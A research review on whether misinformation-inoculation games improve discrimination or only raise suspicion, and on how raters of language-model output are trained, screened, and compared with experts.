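The gap between players' ratings of genuine and misleading posts grew by only 0.18 points. The study had no comparison group, players saw the same nine posts twice, and they had chosen both to play the game and to answer the survey.

In a second experiment, 972 players rated the accuracy of headlines that used none of the six techniques. Their ratings of the false headlines fell by 0.10 standard deviations, about a quarter of the effect in the first experiment. Roozenbeek and colleagues count this as protection against misinformation that the game doesn't cover. But ratings of genuine news had fallen just as much in the first experiment, so players may have become slightly more suspicious of everything.

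### Better judgment or more suspicion?

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, tested that explanation with data from five earlier papers. Four were on Bad News and one was on Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. For each player, they calculated the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the player told true news from false, and a separate measure of how readily the player called any news false.

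That readiness rose significantly in seven of the eight groups of players, but discrimination improved significantly in only three. In one of these three, the comparison group improved almost as much, and the other two had no comparison group. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games did not improve discrimination when the true and false items were comparable, and might do harm by making people distrust accurate news.

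Two later reanalyses reached opposite conclusions. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, found that games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* found that prebunking made people more suspicious without improving discrimination.

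| Reanalysis | What it covers | People | Discrimination | Readiness to call news false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Two games, from five papers | Over 17,000 | No improvement | Higher |
| Simchon and colleagues | 33 experiments with games or videos | 37,025 | Better | No change |
| *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* | 30 experiments with many kinds of prebunking | 30,530 | No improvement | Higher |

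### Why the reanalyses disagree

The preprint's negative result mostly concerns methods other than inoculation. Of the 19,260 people in its main analysis, only 729 received inoculation, while 5,015 received media literacy training. A larger analysis of all 30,530 people included 2,711 who received inoculation and another 1,466 who received it with feedback.

Its researchers also discarded information. They converted ratings into verdicts of true or false, dropped any rating at the exact middle of a scale, and excluded people who had missing values as a result. This removed 28% of participants. It could exclude someone who was unsure about a false story before a lesson and rejected it afterwards, even though that is the kind of improvement a lesson should produce.

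The other two reanalyses disagree less about discrimination than they seem to. In Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's results, the average area under the ROC curve rose in seven of the eight groups of players and stayed the same in the eighth. The average rise was about 0.02, which is equivalent to a gain in d′ of 0.1 to 0.15, while the five comparison groups had almost no rise. Several experiments were too small to detect a gain of that size, and some used very few posts. The survey that supplied more than three-quarters of the participants had three false posts and two true ones.

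Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates the effects in all 33 experiments together and so can detect a small gain that appears in most of them. It is harder to explain why they found no increase in suspicion when Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found a clear one. The experiments included videos, which may make people less suspicious than the games do, but that is a guess.

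The choice of test items could also explain a good deal. Roozenbeek and colleagues say that researchers testing Bad News chose misleading posts mainly because the posts used a technique from the game, whether or not they were entirely false. Such a test measures whether players can recognise the techniques they have just learned. That is a real skill, but players could gain it without getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

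In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article about the dispute, Stafford also points out that all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes the method. If they share a flaw, such as false posts with unrealistically obvious warning signs, adding more of them doesn't remove it. Stafford cites an independent experiment by Hoes and colleagues (2024), in which people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. Even so, the larger reanalysis made Stafford more inclined to believe that inoculation works.

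Prebunking games probably make people slightly better at recognising the techniques they teach, but it is doubtful whether they make them better at judging what is true.

*How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024) registered a plan to calculate d′ and c for experiments by many different groups, which may provide a more independent answer. Pfänder and Altay (2025) presented partial data from this project in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*. They had 13 experiments, none of which tested a prebunking game, and said it was not yet clear whether interventions against misinformation improve discrimination or just make people more sceptical.

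They had earlier found that people made more errors on true news than on false news in 203 of 303 comparisons from 67 papers. A game that makes people more suspicious would therefore push them further toward doubting true news, the error they already tend to make.

### Adding feedback to the game

Players of Bad News spend 15 minutes making fake news but never practise recognising real examples of it. Leder and colleagues tried to correct this by adding an exercise at the end, in which players rated a mix of genuine and misleading posts, said which technique, if any, each one used, and then learned the right answer.

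In two laboratory experiments with 191 and 321 people, players who did this exercise were better a week later at telling misinformation from genuine news than players who had no feedback. In the first experiment, the final test used posts that players had not received feedback on, so they could not have done better just by remembering the answers.

Four more experiments ran inside Bad News and a similar game, Harmony Square. Feedback again improved discrimination, mainly because players became better at recognising genuine news. But Leder and colleagues could not assign these players to groups at random. They compared people who had played at different times, and those people may have differed in other ways.

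Novices learning to search baggage X-rays likewise raised fewer false alarms when they studied safe objects as well as threats. A course on AI errors should therefore tell trainees when they have wrongly rejected correct work.

The preprint found no effect of feedback on its own, but only 57 people in its data had received it.

### How quickly the effects fade

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with 11,759 people in total to measure how long inoculation lasts (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*). They tested a text, the game Bad News and a short video, and gave some people a second dose, or booster, after eight or nine days. The table shows the difference from the comparison group in standard deviations.

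| | Straight after | 8 or 9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video (last experiment) | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half of its effect in the first eight days and much less over the next three weeks. Maertens and colleagues compare this to a forgetting curve, which is steepest at the start. If training in error detection fades the same way, the best time for a refresher is within days, not at the next yearly course. The trained BMJ reviewers also lost part of their lead over untrained colleagues, but nobody tested them often enough to show when this happened.

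Texts and games were tested differently, so we can't conclude from the table that the effects of texts last longer. The text explained why a petition that cast doubt on the scientific consensus about climate change was misleading. In the test, people saw the petition and then estimated what percentage of climate scientists believe that humans are causing climate change. They only had to remember one rebuttal, while players of Bad News had to apply six techniques to posts on many topics.

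The test of Bad News also counted only ratings of misleading posts, so the large effect straight after the game could partly have been general suspicion, and so could whatever part of it later faded. Many people dropped out, including 47% of those due to return after 29 days. The groups averaged 135 people instead of the planned 220, so the test could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

The video experiments come closest to measuring error detection. The video explained how emotional language can mislead, and people then rated how manipulative ten posts were. Each post had a neutral and a manipulative version that told the same story, and each person saw one version at random. The experiments measured the difference between people's average ratings of the manipulative and neutral versions. Higham and colleagues have shown that such differences depend partly on how people use the rating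 scale, but general suspicion alone should not increase them much.

In the last video experiment, people kept 78% of the original effect for 29 days without a booster. But everyone had rated posts straight after the video, which may have helped them remember it. Maertens and colleagues count a test like this as a kind of booster, and they report that without a booster, the effects of the game and the video were no longer statistically significant within two weeks. A short test at the end of a course might therefore make its effects last longer.

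In the preprint's more hopeful account of durability, discrimination improves after three to four weeks. But the figures in its supplement suggest that the comparison groups improved too. Inoculation's advantage over no training appears to have shrunk by about 0.22 in d′ over four weeks (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.33).

### What should a booster contain?

In the last video experiment, some people saw one of three booster videos after about nine days. One was the original video, another repeated only the warning about misinformation, and the third repeated only the explanation of how emotional language works.

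| Booster | Effect after 29 days |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| Original video | 0.25 |
| Warning only | 0.26 |
| Explanation only | 0.44 |

Only the explanation made a clear difference. The gap between 0.44 and 0.23 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The warning was meant to make people more motivated to resist misinformation, but it didn't. This suggests that a monthly email telling reviewers of AI output that AI makes mistakes would achieve little, and that an email reminding them how to check a reference or a total would help more.

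Maertens and colleagues attribute the results to memory. They gave people a 12-question test on the content of the text, game or video, and in all five experiments the scores predicted resistance to misinformation better than motivation did. This explanation is plausible, but more attentive or more able people may do better on both the memory test and the misinformation test.

The booster results give less support to the memory explanation. Seeing the original video again improved memory slightly more than the explanation-only video did (by 0.33 standard deviations compared with 0.27), but it hardly improved people's judgments. In the game experiment, people who played a five-minute booster version remembered much more than those who had played only once, but their ratings of misleading posts did not differ significantly from the comparison group's. Reading the text twice also greatly improved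 memory, but it did not improve judgments significantly more than reading it once. People may need to remember a lesson to use it, but remembering it doesn't seem to be enough.

Even when a game's effect lasts, players may not have gained a lasting skill. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which the effect of Bad News was still detectable after 13 weeks among players who had regular reminders. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed two experiments from that study, with 58 and 54 players. Averaged over all the later tests, players were much readier to call news false than before the game, but they were not significantly better at telling true news from false, so the reminders may have preserved mostly suspicion. In the first experiment, the area under the ROC curve, which measures this ability to discriminate, was 0.88 both before and after the game.

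### A vaccine game with no clear effect

The most recent trial, reported in *Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians* (Vasiliadis, Cook and colleagues, 2026), used a different game, *Cranky Uncle – Vaccine*. The researchers randomly assigned 198 people to play it or watch a video about climate change. In the game, a cartoon uncle uses tricks such as citing fake experts, and a health worker corrects him. Players earn points in quizzes for recognising the tricks.

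Participants then judged four misleading arguments and two facts about vaccines, for a maximum score of 18. Immediately afterwards, the game group averaged 10.2 and the video group 9.7. Three weeks later, the averages were 10.1 and 9.8. Neither difference was statistically significant, even though the researchers had adapted the misleading arguments from the game's quizzes. The game also had no significant effect on attitudes to vaccines or trust in institutions.

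The game may still help, because the 95% confidence interval for the first difference runs from −0.3 to 1.2 points. A gain of 1.2 points is about half a standard deviation, which would be a good result for a game of 10 to 30 minutes. Twenty-six of the 100 people in the game group dropped out before or during the game, compared with three of the 98 in the video group, so the researchers had to estimate the missing scores.

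The result casts doubt on some earlier, more favourable results. Versions of the game for Kenya, Uganda, Ghana and Rwanda had done well in studies that tested players before and after playing but had no comparison group. In the Australian trial, the scores of people who watched a video about the climate also rose by almost a point. Without a comparison group, the game would have appeared to cause all of its players' improvement.

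### Manipulation and honest mistakes

To the extent that inoculation against manipulation techniques works, it works because the manipulation is visible in the wording. Anyone who has learned how conspiracy theories sound will be suspicious of a headline about a "shadow elite". An ordinary AI error has no such visible sign, as the averaged and summed film charts showed.

The closest comparison to this in the research on Bad News is an experiment with false headlines that used none of the six techniques, where the effect was 0.10 standard deviations and even that may have been due to suspicion. A game about AI errors that taught people to notice suspicious wording would probably do no better.

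The analogy is closer when an AI system is persuading someone, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Flattery and sycophancy (agreeing too readily with what a user already believes) recur in what AI systems write, and people could in principle learn to recognise these patterns from weakened examples.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes training of this kind for ordinary users of AI. Learners first use AI for tasks where a failure does little harm, such as creative ones, and then for tasks where facts or personal values are at stake. Along the way, they encounter the system's failures, including false statements and sycophancy. For each output, they decide whether to accept it, verify it or ask an expert. Komissarov expects learners to start out enthusiastic, become disappointed, and then judge more accurately when to trust the system, and argues that a lecture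 can't replace the experience of being fooled.

Komissarov recognises some limits of the analogy. A propagandist intends to mislead, whereas a chatbot produces misleading answers as a by-product of how companies train it. Inoculation traditionally protects a belief that people already hold, but AI users need to learn a new skill. Komissarov also suspects that a 90-second video would be too short to teach it.

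The evidence for the proposal is informal observation from teaching. Students in several courses accepted AI output uncritically at first, became frustrated halfway through, and were more selective by the end. Komissarov says that applying inoculation theory to AI is untested. Nobody measured whether the students caught more errors, or compared them with others who had used AI for the same period without taking one of the courses.

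Other research gives mixed support to the claim that people have to be fooled before they learn. Jones and colleagues found that being fooled teaches people little if nobody tells them the right answers. In Maertens and colleagues' experiments, the plain text still had a measurable effect after a month, while the game, which gave people far more experience of manipulation, did not. The text's test was easier, since the text prepared people for one particular falsehood. For reviewers of AI output, the nearest equivalent would be a lesson that shows how to check for one recurring error, such as invented references, and repeats the method about a week later.

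## How are people who rate language-model outputs trained and selected?

Some people already take short courses in judging AI output because developers and researchers pay them to compare a model's answers, score them or mark the errors in them. Many of these raters have to pass a test before they start work. The process produces many scores, but few of them show whether the raters learned anything from the courses.

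### What a wrong judgement does

A rater picks the better of two answers, and developers train the model to write answers more like the chosen one. If raters prefer a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one, the model learns to write fluent false answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that there is often no correct answer to check such preferences against, and that it is hard to measure how much bad judgements harm the finished model.

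Raters' judgements are also used to score models, and inaccurate rating hides real differences between them. Suppose one model makes an error in 10% of its answers and another in 8%, and raters flag 45% of the answers that contain errors and 10% of those that don't. They will flag 13.5% of the first model's answers and 12.8% of the second's. The gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.7, so a small study could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

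Raters can also inflate a model's score. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people did subjective labelling tasks, some of whom saw suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them and felt more confident, but worked no faster. When the researchers tested a model against these people's labels, its score for some labels was up to 0.56 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they used labels from people working alone.

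### From guidelines to hidden test items

Most projects start with written guidelines, and clear guidelines improve accuracy. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, randomly assigned 307 people to label images using precise rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard. People with precise rules were 14% more accurate than those with the vague standard, while a bonus for accuracy added only 3%. With both rules and a bonus, people labelled about 87% of images correctly, but they took 32% longer than those with neither. As with a checklist, these results show the effect of having the rules at hand. The study did not test the raters without them.

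Breaking up a question can also help. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues asked people to decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. In a pilot that used a single question, agreement was 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement in a later pilot was 0.49 on a similar scale. But those raters had passed a qualification test that two of the eight recruits did not pass, so selection may account for some of the rise.

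After reading the guidelines, raters study worked examples and practise. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) describes the most thorough training of this kind. Raters received nine pages of instructions with examples, then practised on five difficult cases for each of three tasks. The researchers checked their work by hand and gave detailed feedback. Raters who made major mistakes got five more cases, until everyone understood the instructions. The training took about two weeks. The choice of examples matters because, as *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns, training can bias raters towards whatever the examples show.

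A qualification test then compares the rater's answers with an answer key, which the researchers usually write themselves. For *MENLO* (2025), a project on how natural AI answers sound in 47 languages, the pass mark was 80%, and raters who scored lower had to retrain.

In a calibration session, raters judge the same items separately and then discuss where they differed. The three contractors in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) each scored five conversations with a voice assistant on eight qualities. They then met with a moderator and agreed on how to read the ambiguous parts of the scoring guide before rating 209 conversations. *Thomson* (2026) recommends choosing hard, varied cases for these sessions and naming a neutral expert in advance to break ties.

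Checks continue once the real work begins, because someone who passes a test at the start may be careless later. Employers can mix in items with known answers, much as airports add fake weapons to X-ray images. They can also give some items to two or more people and send the disputed ones back for discussion. During the work for *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024), one qualified worker began submitting labels much too quickly, most of which disagreed with the majority, and the researchers removed the worker from the project.

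### How 230 applicants became 45 raters

Some of these steps are meant to improve raters' work, and others are only used to select which raters stay. Both raise the average quality of the ratings, so it is easy to mistake the effect of selection for an effect of training.

For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues had people find errors in short AI-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Raters compared each text with the data it was based on, marked every faulty passage and put it in one of six categories, such as "contradictory" or "misleading". The applicants were native English speakers with more than 100 completed jobs on a crowd-work website and an approval rate above 99%. They took a detailed tutorial, then marked five test texts.

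To pass, they needed an F1 score above 0.5 when the researchers compared their marks with their own. F1 combines recall, which is the share of the real errors that a rater marks, and precision, which is the share of the rater's marks that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a text has four errors, and a rater marks five passages, two of which are real errors. Recall is 2/4 = 0.5 and precision is 2/5 = 0.4, so F1 is 0.4/0.9 = 0.44, and the rater fails. Kasner and colleagues' version also gives partial credit when two marks overlap without matching exactly.

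Of the 230 people who took the test, 50 passed and 45 accepted the job. Some of the researchers would have failed a similar test. Seven of them had marked the same 12 texts, and their average agreement with one another was also an F1 of 0.44. The researchers picked the five test texts by hand from those 12, so the five may have been clearer than the rest. Still, an applicant could fail by disagreeing with an answer key that the researchers might have disputed.

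Another weakness of F1 as a pass mark is that it depends on how common errors are. A reviewer who flags 80% of faulty items and 10% of correct ones has an F1 of 0.84 if half the items are faulty, but only 0.24 if 2% are.

A filter like this improves the data even if the tutorial teaches nothing. Suppose 50 of the 230 applicants would always score 0.6 and the other 180 would always score 0.3. Keeping only the 50 raises the average from 0.37 to 0.6. Kasner and colleagues did not set out to measure learning, and their figures can't be used to measure it, because every applicant saw the tutorial and nobody took a test beforehand. They could have measured how much the tutorial helped by testing a random half of the applicants before it and the other half after it.

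The results of retraining people who fail can be misleading in a similar way. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, someone who knows the answer to 75% of the possible questions has a 53% chance of passing. With a second attempt on new questions, the chance of passing at least once is 77%. Even a worthless course given between the two attempts would appear to work for about half of the people at this level who failed the first.

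The filter also let through a lot of poor work. The researchers later checked 108 marks made by the qualified raters and judged 49 of them fully correct. Another 17 pointed to a real problem but named the wrong category, four were partly correct, 31 were wrong and seven were undecidable. Only one researcher judged each mark, and the researchers disagreed often enough that a different judge might have reached a different total. The check did not cover errors that the raters missed.

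### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

When nobody knows the right answers, projects often measure how much raters agree. If two people answer yes-or-no questions and differ on 20% of them, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't be above 90%. But agreement doesn't show that raters are right, because they can all make the same mistake, as all 12 EduPanel experts did about DNA copying.

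Selecting raters can produce agreement by itself. For *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of common-sense judgements about how long things last, the researchers repeatedly deleted all the answers of the worker with the lowest estimated competence until agreement reached 0.6. This procedure guaranteed the 0.6 figure, so it is weak evidence of how hard the task was or how well people did it.

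Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tested whether raters who agree are also right in *A Needle in a Haystack*. They gave 200 crowd workers instructions and examples for judging summaries, then a test, then an hour-long task to see who would keep going. Twelve passed, at a cost of about $43 each. Eight of them finished a further task, comparing summaries with a reference summary, and their agreement was 0.534, compared with 0.080 among workers who had not been screened.

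On a sample of 50 of those questions, however, the selected workers' scores had almost no correlation with expert judgements (0.03). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the workers may have been fairly accurate or may have tended to contradict the experts. Zhang, Mille and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not guarantee correct ratings. In the hour-long task, the workers agreed with one another more than three language researchers did, but agreement does not establish accuracy.

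Agreement among raters is more informative when someone has checked how well it predicts correct answers on the task. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, an expert on the subject labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the raters' answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the raters had been unanimous. After such a check, a project could reasonably trust its unanimous answers and send the others to an expert. But these raters were judging the tone of comments written by people, and a false statement in fluent AI text is more likely to fool all the raters at once.

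### Planting false marks in a translator's work

Reviewers can check a rater's work. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed marks that flagged errors in news articles translated from Chinese into English and from English into German. The marks came from the translator reviewing them, a different translator or an AI system, and the reviewers did not know which. They could delete or change any mark and add new ones.

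To test whether reviewers trusted the existing marks too much, the researchers added false ones to one document for each language pair. They chose one or two words at random in places where none of three earlier translators had found an error, and marked them as major errors. Most training instead plants errors in the work itself.

| Marks under review | Kept unchanged (Chinese–English) | Kept unchanged (English–German) | New marks per 100 old ones (Chinese–English) | New marks per 100 old ones (English–German) |
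|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own | 81.3% | 83.4% | 30 | 41 |
| Another translator's | 61.9% | 67.3% | 59 | 55 |
| An AI system's | 48.0% | 47.5% | 174 | 202 |
| Planted false marks | 12.8% | 24.8% | – | – |

Riley and colleagues had expected reviewers to keep almost none of the false marks. A few reviewers raised the averages considerably, including one who kept 78.8%. The median reviewer kept 8.8% in one language pair and 13.5% in the other. Randomly placed marks should be easy to reject, since most have no error near them. Reviewers would probably keep a plausible but mistaken complaint about a difficult phrase more often.

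The table also shows how much people miss on a first reading. Translators who went over their own work again added 30 to 41 new marks for every 100 they had already made. Employers may therefore be able to catch more errors simply by asking for a second look, though this doesn't necessarily make people better at finding errors.

The researchers checked whether the extra marks were right by comparing translators who had worked on separate copies. After both sides made a second pass, the overlap between their marks rose from about 0.31 to 0.37 for Chinese–English and from about 0.33 to 0.39 for English–German. This is better evidence than ordinary agreement because neither side could have copied from the other, but people who mark more text will also overlap more by chance. The two sides also agreed more often on which of two translations was better, which is harder to explain by chance overlap.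 Planting some real errors as well would have tested accuracy directly.

### Does training make raters more accurate?

Very little has been published on how people who rate language-model output are trained and selected. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 research papers. Recruitment methods were reported for 90.4% of the tasks, but whether people received training was reported for only 18.7%. Studies that evaluated models gave less detail than those that built datasets. Some researchers may have trained their raters without mentioning it.

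Developers' own accounts describe the steps they used to prepare raters but don't test whether those steps worked. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish language models, reports that every rater had to judge 100 samples with known answers before starting work, and says this laid the foundation for high agreement. Neither *PLLuM* nor the accounts of MENLO and the voice-assistant study compare trained raters with untrained ones.

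The closest thing to such a comparison is an IBM study, *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025). It followed two groups for about a year as they wrote difficult conversations with a chatbot and corrected its answers. Seven IBM staff could ask the researchers questions and got personal feedback immediately, while forty outside workers got theirs in batches through an intermediary.

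In a pilot, both groups' conversations were too easy. The staff averaged 1.5 corrected answers per conversation and the outside workers 1.1. After feedback, the averages were 7.0 and 3.0. The staff's average was higher partly because they wrote longer conversations, but they also corrected a larger share of the chatbot's answers (92%, compared with 71% for the outside workers). Reviewers later kept 87% of the staff's conversations and 69% of the outside workers'.

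Direct feedback may well have helped, but the groups differed in other ways. Most of the staff had at least five years' experience, while most of the outside workers who answered a survey had less than three. IBM paid its staff by the hour but paid the outside workers for each accepted conversation, which rewards speed. The number of corrections also depends on how hard the conversations were for the chatbot, and a rater can change an answer that was already right.

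Psychologists and medical schools have studied rater training for much longer, mostly with people who assess employees or students. The usual method, frame-of-reference training, gives raters a shared standard by showing them examples of good and bad performance. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined the earlier studies and concluded that this method makes ratings more accurate. But many of those studies had weak comparison groups, according to *Rater training*, a later experiment that separated the parts of a course and used a stricter control.

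In that experiment, repeated practice at rating improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice improved it further. The lesson about the standard increased agreement among raters but did not make them more accurate than the control group, so measuring agreement alone would have made the lesson look successful.

Trials of rater training for doctors have been small and mostly disappointing. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' stitching, and found no significant effect. *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes a trial in which 44 surgeons took either a longer or a shorter course. Accuracy was 88% with the longer course and 80% with the shorter one, a difference that could be due to chance. In a study of 21 doctors described in *Examiner training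 and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a 90-minute calibration workshop had no measurable effect on accuracy but made the doctors stricter.

Training looks much more effective in studies without a comparison group. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, agreement between people who rated doctors' teaching rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training. Some of that rise may be real learning, but some could have come from getting used to the rating form.

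If practice with feedback is what works, many raters get too little of it. *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) notes that people who mark exam answers rarely learn immediately whether their scores were right, because preparing such feedback takes a lot of effort. Companies that already hide items with known answers among their raters' work have done most of that preparation. They could show those answers as feedback to a randomly chosen half of their raters and compare the two groups' accuracy on new items a month later.

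## How much of the gap to experts does training close?

A gain in raters' accuracy after training doesn't tell an employer how close they have come to the experts it could hire instead. One way to measure this is the share of the gap that training closes:

share of gap closed = (trained novices − untrained novices) ÷ (experts − untrained novices)

All three groups have to judge the same items. A share of 0% means that training achieved nothing, and 100% means that trained novices did as well as experts. Here is an invented example:

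| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained novices | 40% | 20% | 0.59 |
| Trained novices | 60% | 25% | 0.93 |
| Experts | 80% | 15% | 1.88 |

Non-experts' d′, a measure of how well they distinguish errors from correct work, was 0.59 without training and 0.93 with it. Experts scored 1.88, so training closed 26% of the gap. The figure would be 50% using hit rates alone, because hit rates don't account for the trainees' extra false alarms or the experts' lower false-alarm rate.

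The share of the gap that training closes is unreliable when experts are only slightly better than untrained novices. If experts have a d′ of 1.2 and novices have a d′ of 1.0, a chance gain of 0.1 looks like training closed half the gap.

Few studies test experts, trained novices and untrained novices together. Trials of training usually leave out experts, and studies comparing experts with novices usually include either trained or untrained novices, but not both. In some studies, such as Chauvin and colleagues' study of the COBPeer checklist, experts only supply the answer key and are not scored themselves.

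### Learning to see hip fractures

*Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* (Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues, 2017) came closest to measuring the whole gap. About 140 people with no knowledge of X-rays, mostly students, judged whether images of hips showed a fracture. After each mistake, they saw the image again, with arrows pointing to the fracture if there was one. Nobody taught them any rules. They then took a test on new images from the same collection, as did five certified radiologists and five residents (doctors in their first two years of radiology training).

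Before training, the novices were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their average accuracy generally rose as they saw more images, but it never exceeded the residents', even after 1,280 viewings over two days.

Chen and colleagues plotted the averages on a graph, and later papers give them in round numbers. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) put the best trainees at about 90%, a level comparable to the radiologists'. In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues (2023) put the novices' improvement at about 20%. If that means 20 percentage points, training closed about three-fifths of the gap to the radiologists (20 ÷ 34). If it means accuracy rose by a fifth, from 56% to 67%, training closed about a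 third. In d′, the shares would be about a half and a quarter, assuming that nobody favoured either answer.

These estimates may be too high because the average before training seems to include several people whom Chen and colleagues later left out for doing no better than chance.

The five best trainees in each experiment did much better than the rest. Chen and colleagues estimated that such people would match the radiologists after 1,121 images, or about 52 minutes of practice. They chose the five by their scores on the first half of the test and compared them with the radiologists on the second half, so a lucky first half can't explain the result. Radiologists are also a select group, which makes it fairer to compare their average with the best fifth of the trainees. The result gives employers a reason to test people after training and assign the reviewing to those who do best.

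The choice of practice images also mattered. A group that practised only on images earlier trainees had found fairly hard scored 0.85 standard deviations lower on the test than people who had practised on a random mix, even though the group had done more practice. Training people only on subtle planted errors could have the same effect.

Hip fractures are probably a favourable case for training. Sha and colleagues trained 60 adults to find lung tumours on chest X-rays. The participants did no better than chance before training. After four days of practice, they had improved on both new and familiar images but were still far from perfect. No experts took the test, so we don't know how much of the gap the training closed. Errors in AI-generated reports also vary much more than fractures in a set of hip X-rays.

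### What an automated aid can do for novices

Novices can also get closer to experts without learning anything, if they have help while they work. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified airport screeners with 30 students who had no screening experience and only a few minutes of practice. Both groups looked at 265 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife.

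Half of each group could turn on an aid that put a red frame around a suspected weapon or around the whole bag. The aid flagged every bag with a weapon, but it also flagged some bags without one and sometimes framed the wrong object. The hit and false-alarm rates in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the average d′ and c.

| | d′ | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
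| Students alone | 1.15 | 0.63 | 48% | 11% |
| Students with the aid | 1.49 | 0.30 | 67% | 15% |
| Screeners alone | 2.29 | 0.43 | 76% | 6% |
| Screeners with the aid | 2.33 | 0.17 | 84% | 9% |

The aid closed 30% of the gap in d′ between the students and the unaided screeners (0.34 ÷ 1.14). The share would be 68% by hit rates alone, but much of that came from the students flagging bags more readily. If the curve for bags with weapons is twice as wide as the one for safe bags (s = 0.5), the share is about 44%. When the students had to click on the weapon, they located 42% of weapons without the aid and 57% with it. Unaided screeners located 74%, so the aid closed 46% of the gap in locating weapons.

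The students could have gained more from the aid. Every bag it cleared was safe, but the students still flagged about 12% of those bags, compared with 4% for the screeners. Nobody had told them that the aid never missed a weapon. A novice with an automated checker therefore also needs to know what kinds of mistakes the checker makes.

The screeners' advantage came from selection as well as long practice. They had worked in the job for 16 months on average, and European rules require at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. In Chavaillaz and colleagues' four-year study of 5,717 screeners, detection improved quickly over roughly the first 50 hours of computer training and more slowly after that. Most courses for people who review AI output are much shorter.

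### Experts and non-experts with the same instructions

Studies of text have compared experts with non-experts who received the same instructions. These studies had no matching untrained group, so they can show how large a gap remains but not how much the instructions narrowed it.

The translation study by Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, gave the non-experts the most thorough preparation. Its 35 professional translators and 82 non-expert assessors marked errors in English-to-Russian translations, most of them by AI systems. The assessors were native Russian speakers with advanced English who needed no training or experience in translation. Both groups had the same training materials and took part in a session to discuss difficult cases. Only the translators had to pass an editing test and an interview.

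The researchers compared each person's marks with those of two other translators who had worked on the same texts.

| | Errors found | Serious errors found | Marks that matched an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 46.8% | 65.3% | 44.3% |
| Assessors who saw two translations together | 39.3% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| Assessors who saw one translation at a time | 31.8% | 49.8% | 46.4% |

The fair comparison is between the translators and the first group of assessors, since both saw two translations together. Those assessors found 7.5 percentage points fewer errors, but their marks were at least as likely as the translators' to match an error. Some of the gap may come from effort, as translators took a median of 14 minutes per text and assessors took five. Seeing a second version of the same text was also associated with a gain of 7.5 points, equal to the remaining gap. A reviewer of AI output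 could get a second version by running the same request again.

Annotators from a yearly contest for translation systems, another group in the study, can't serve as the untrained baseline because they followed different instructions, spent only about a minute on each text and marked far fewer errors. They found only 12.3% of the errors, so using them as the baseline would imply that training had closed 78% of the gap, but that figure would be meaningless.

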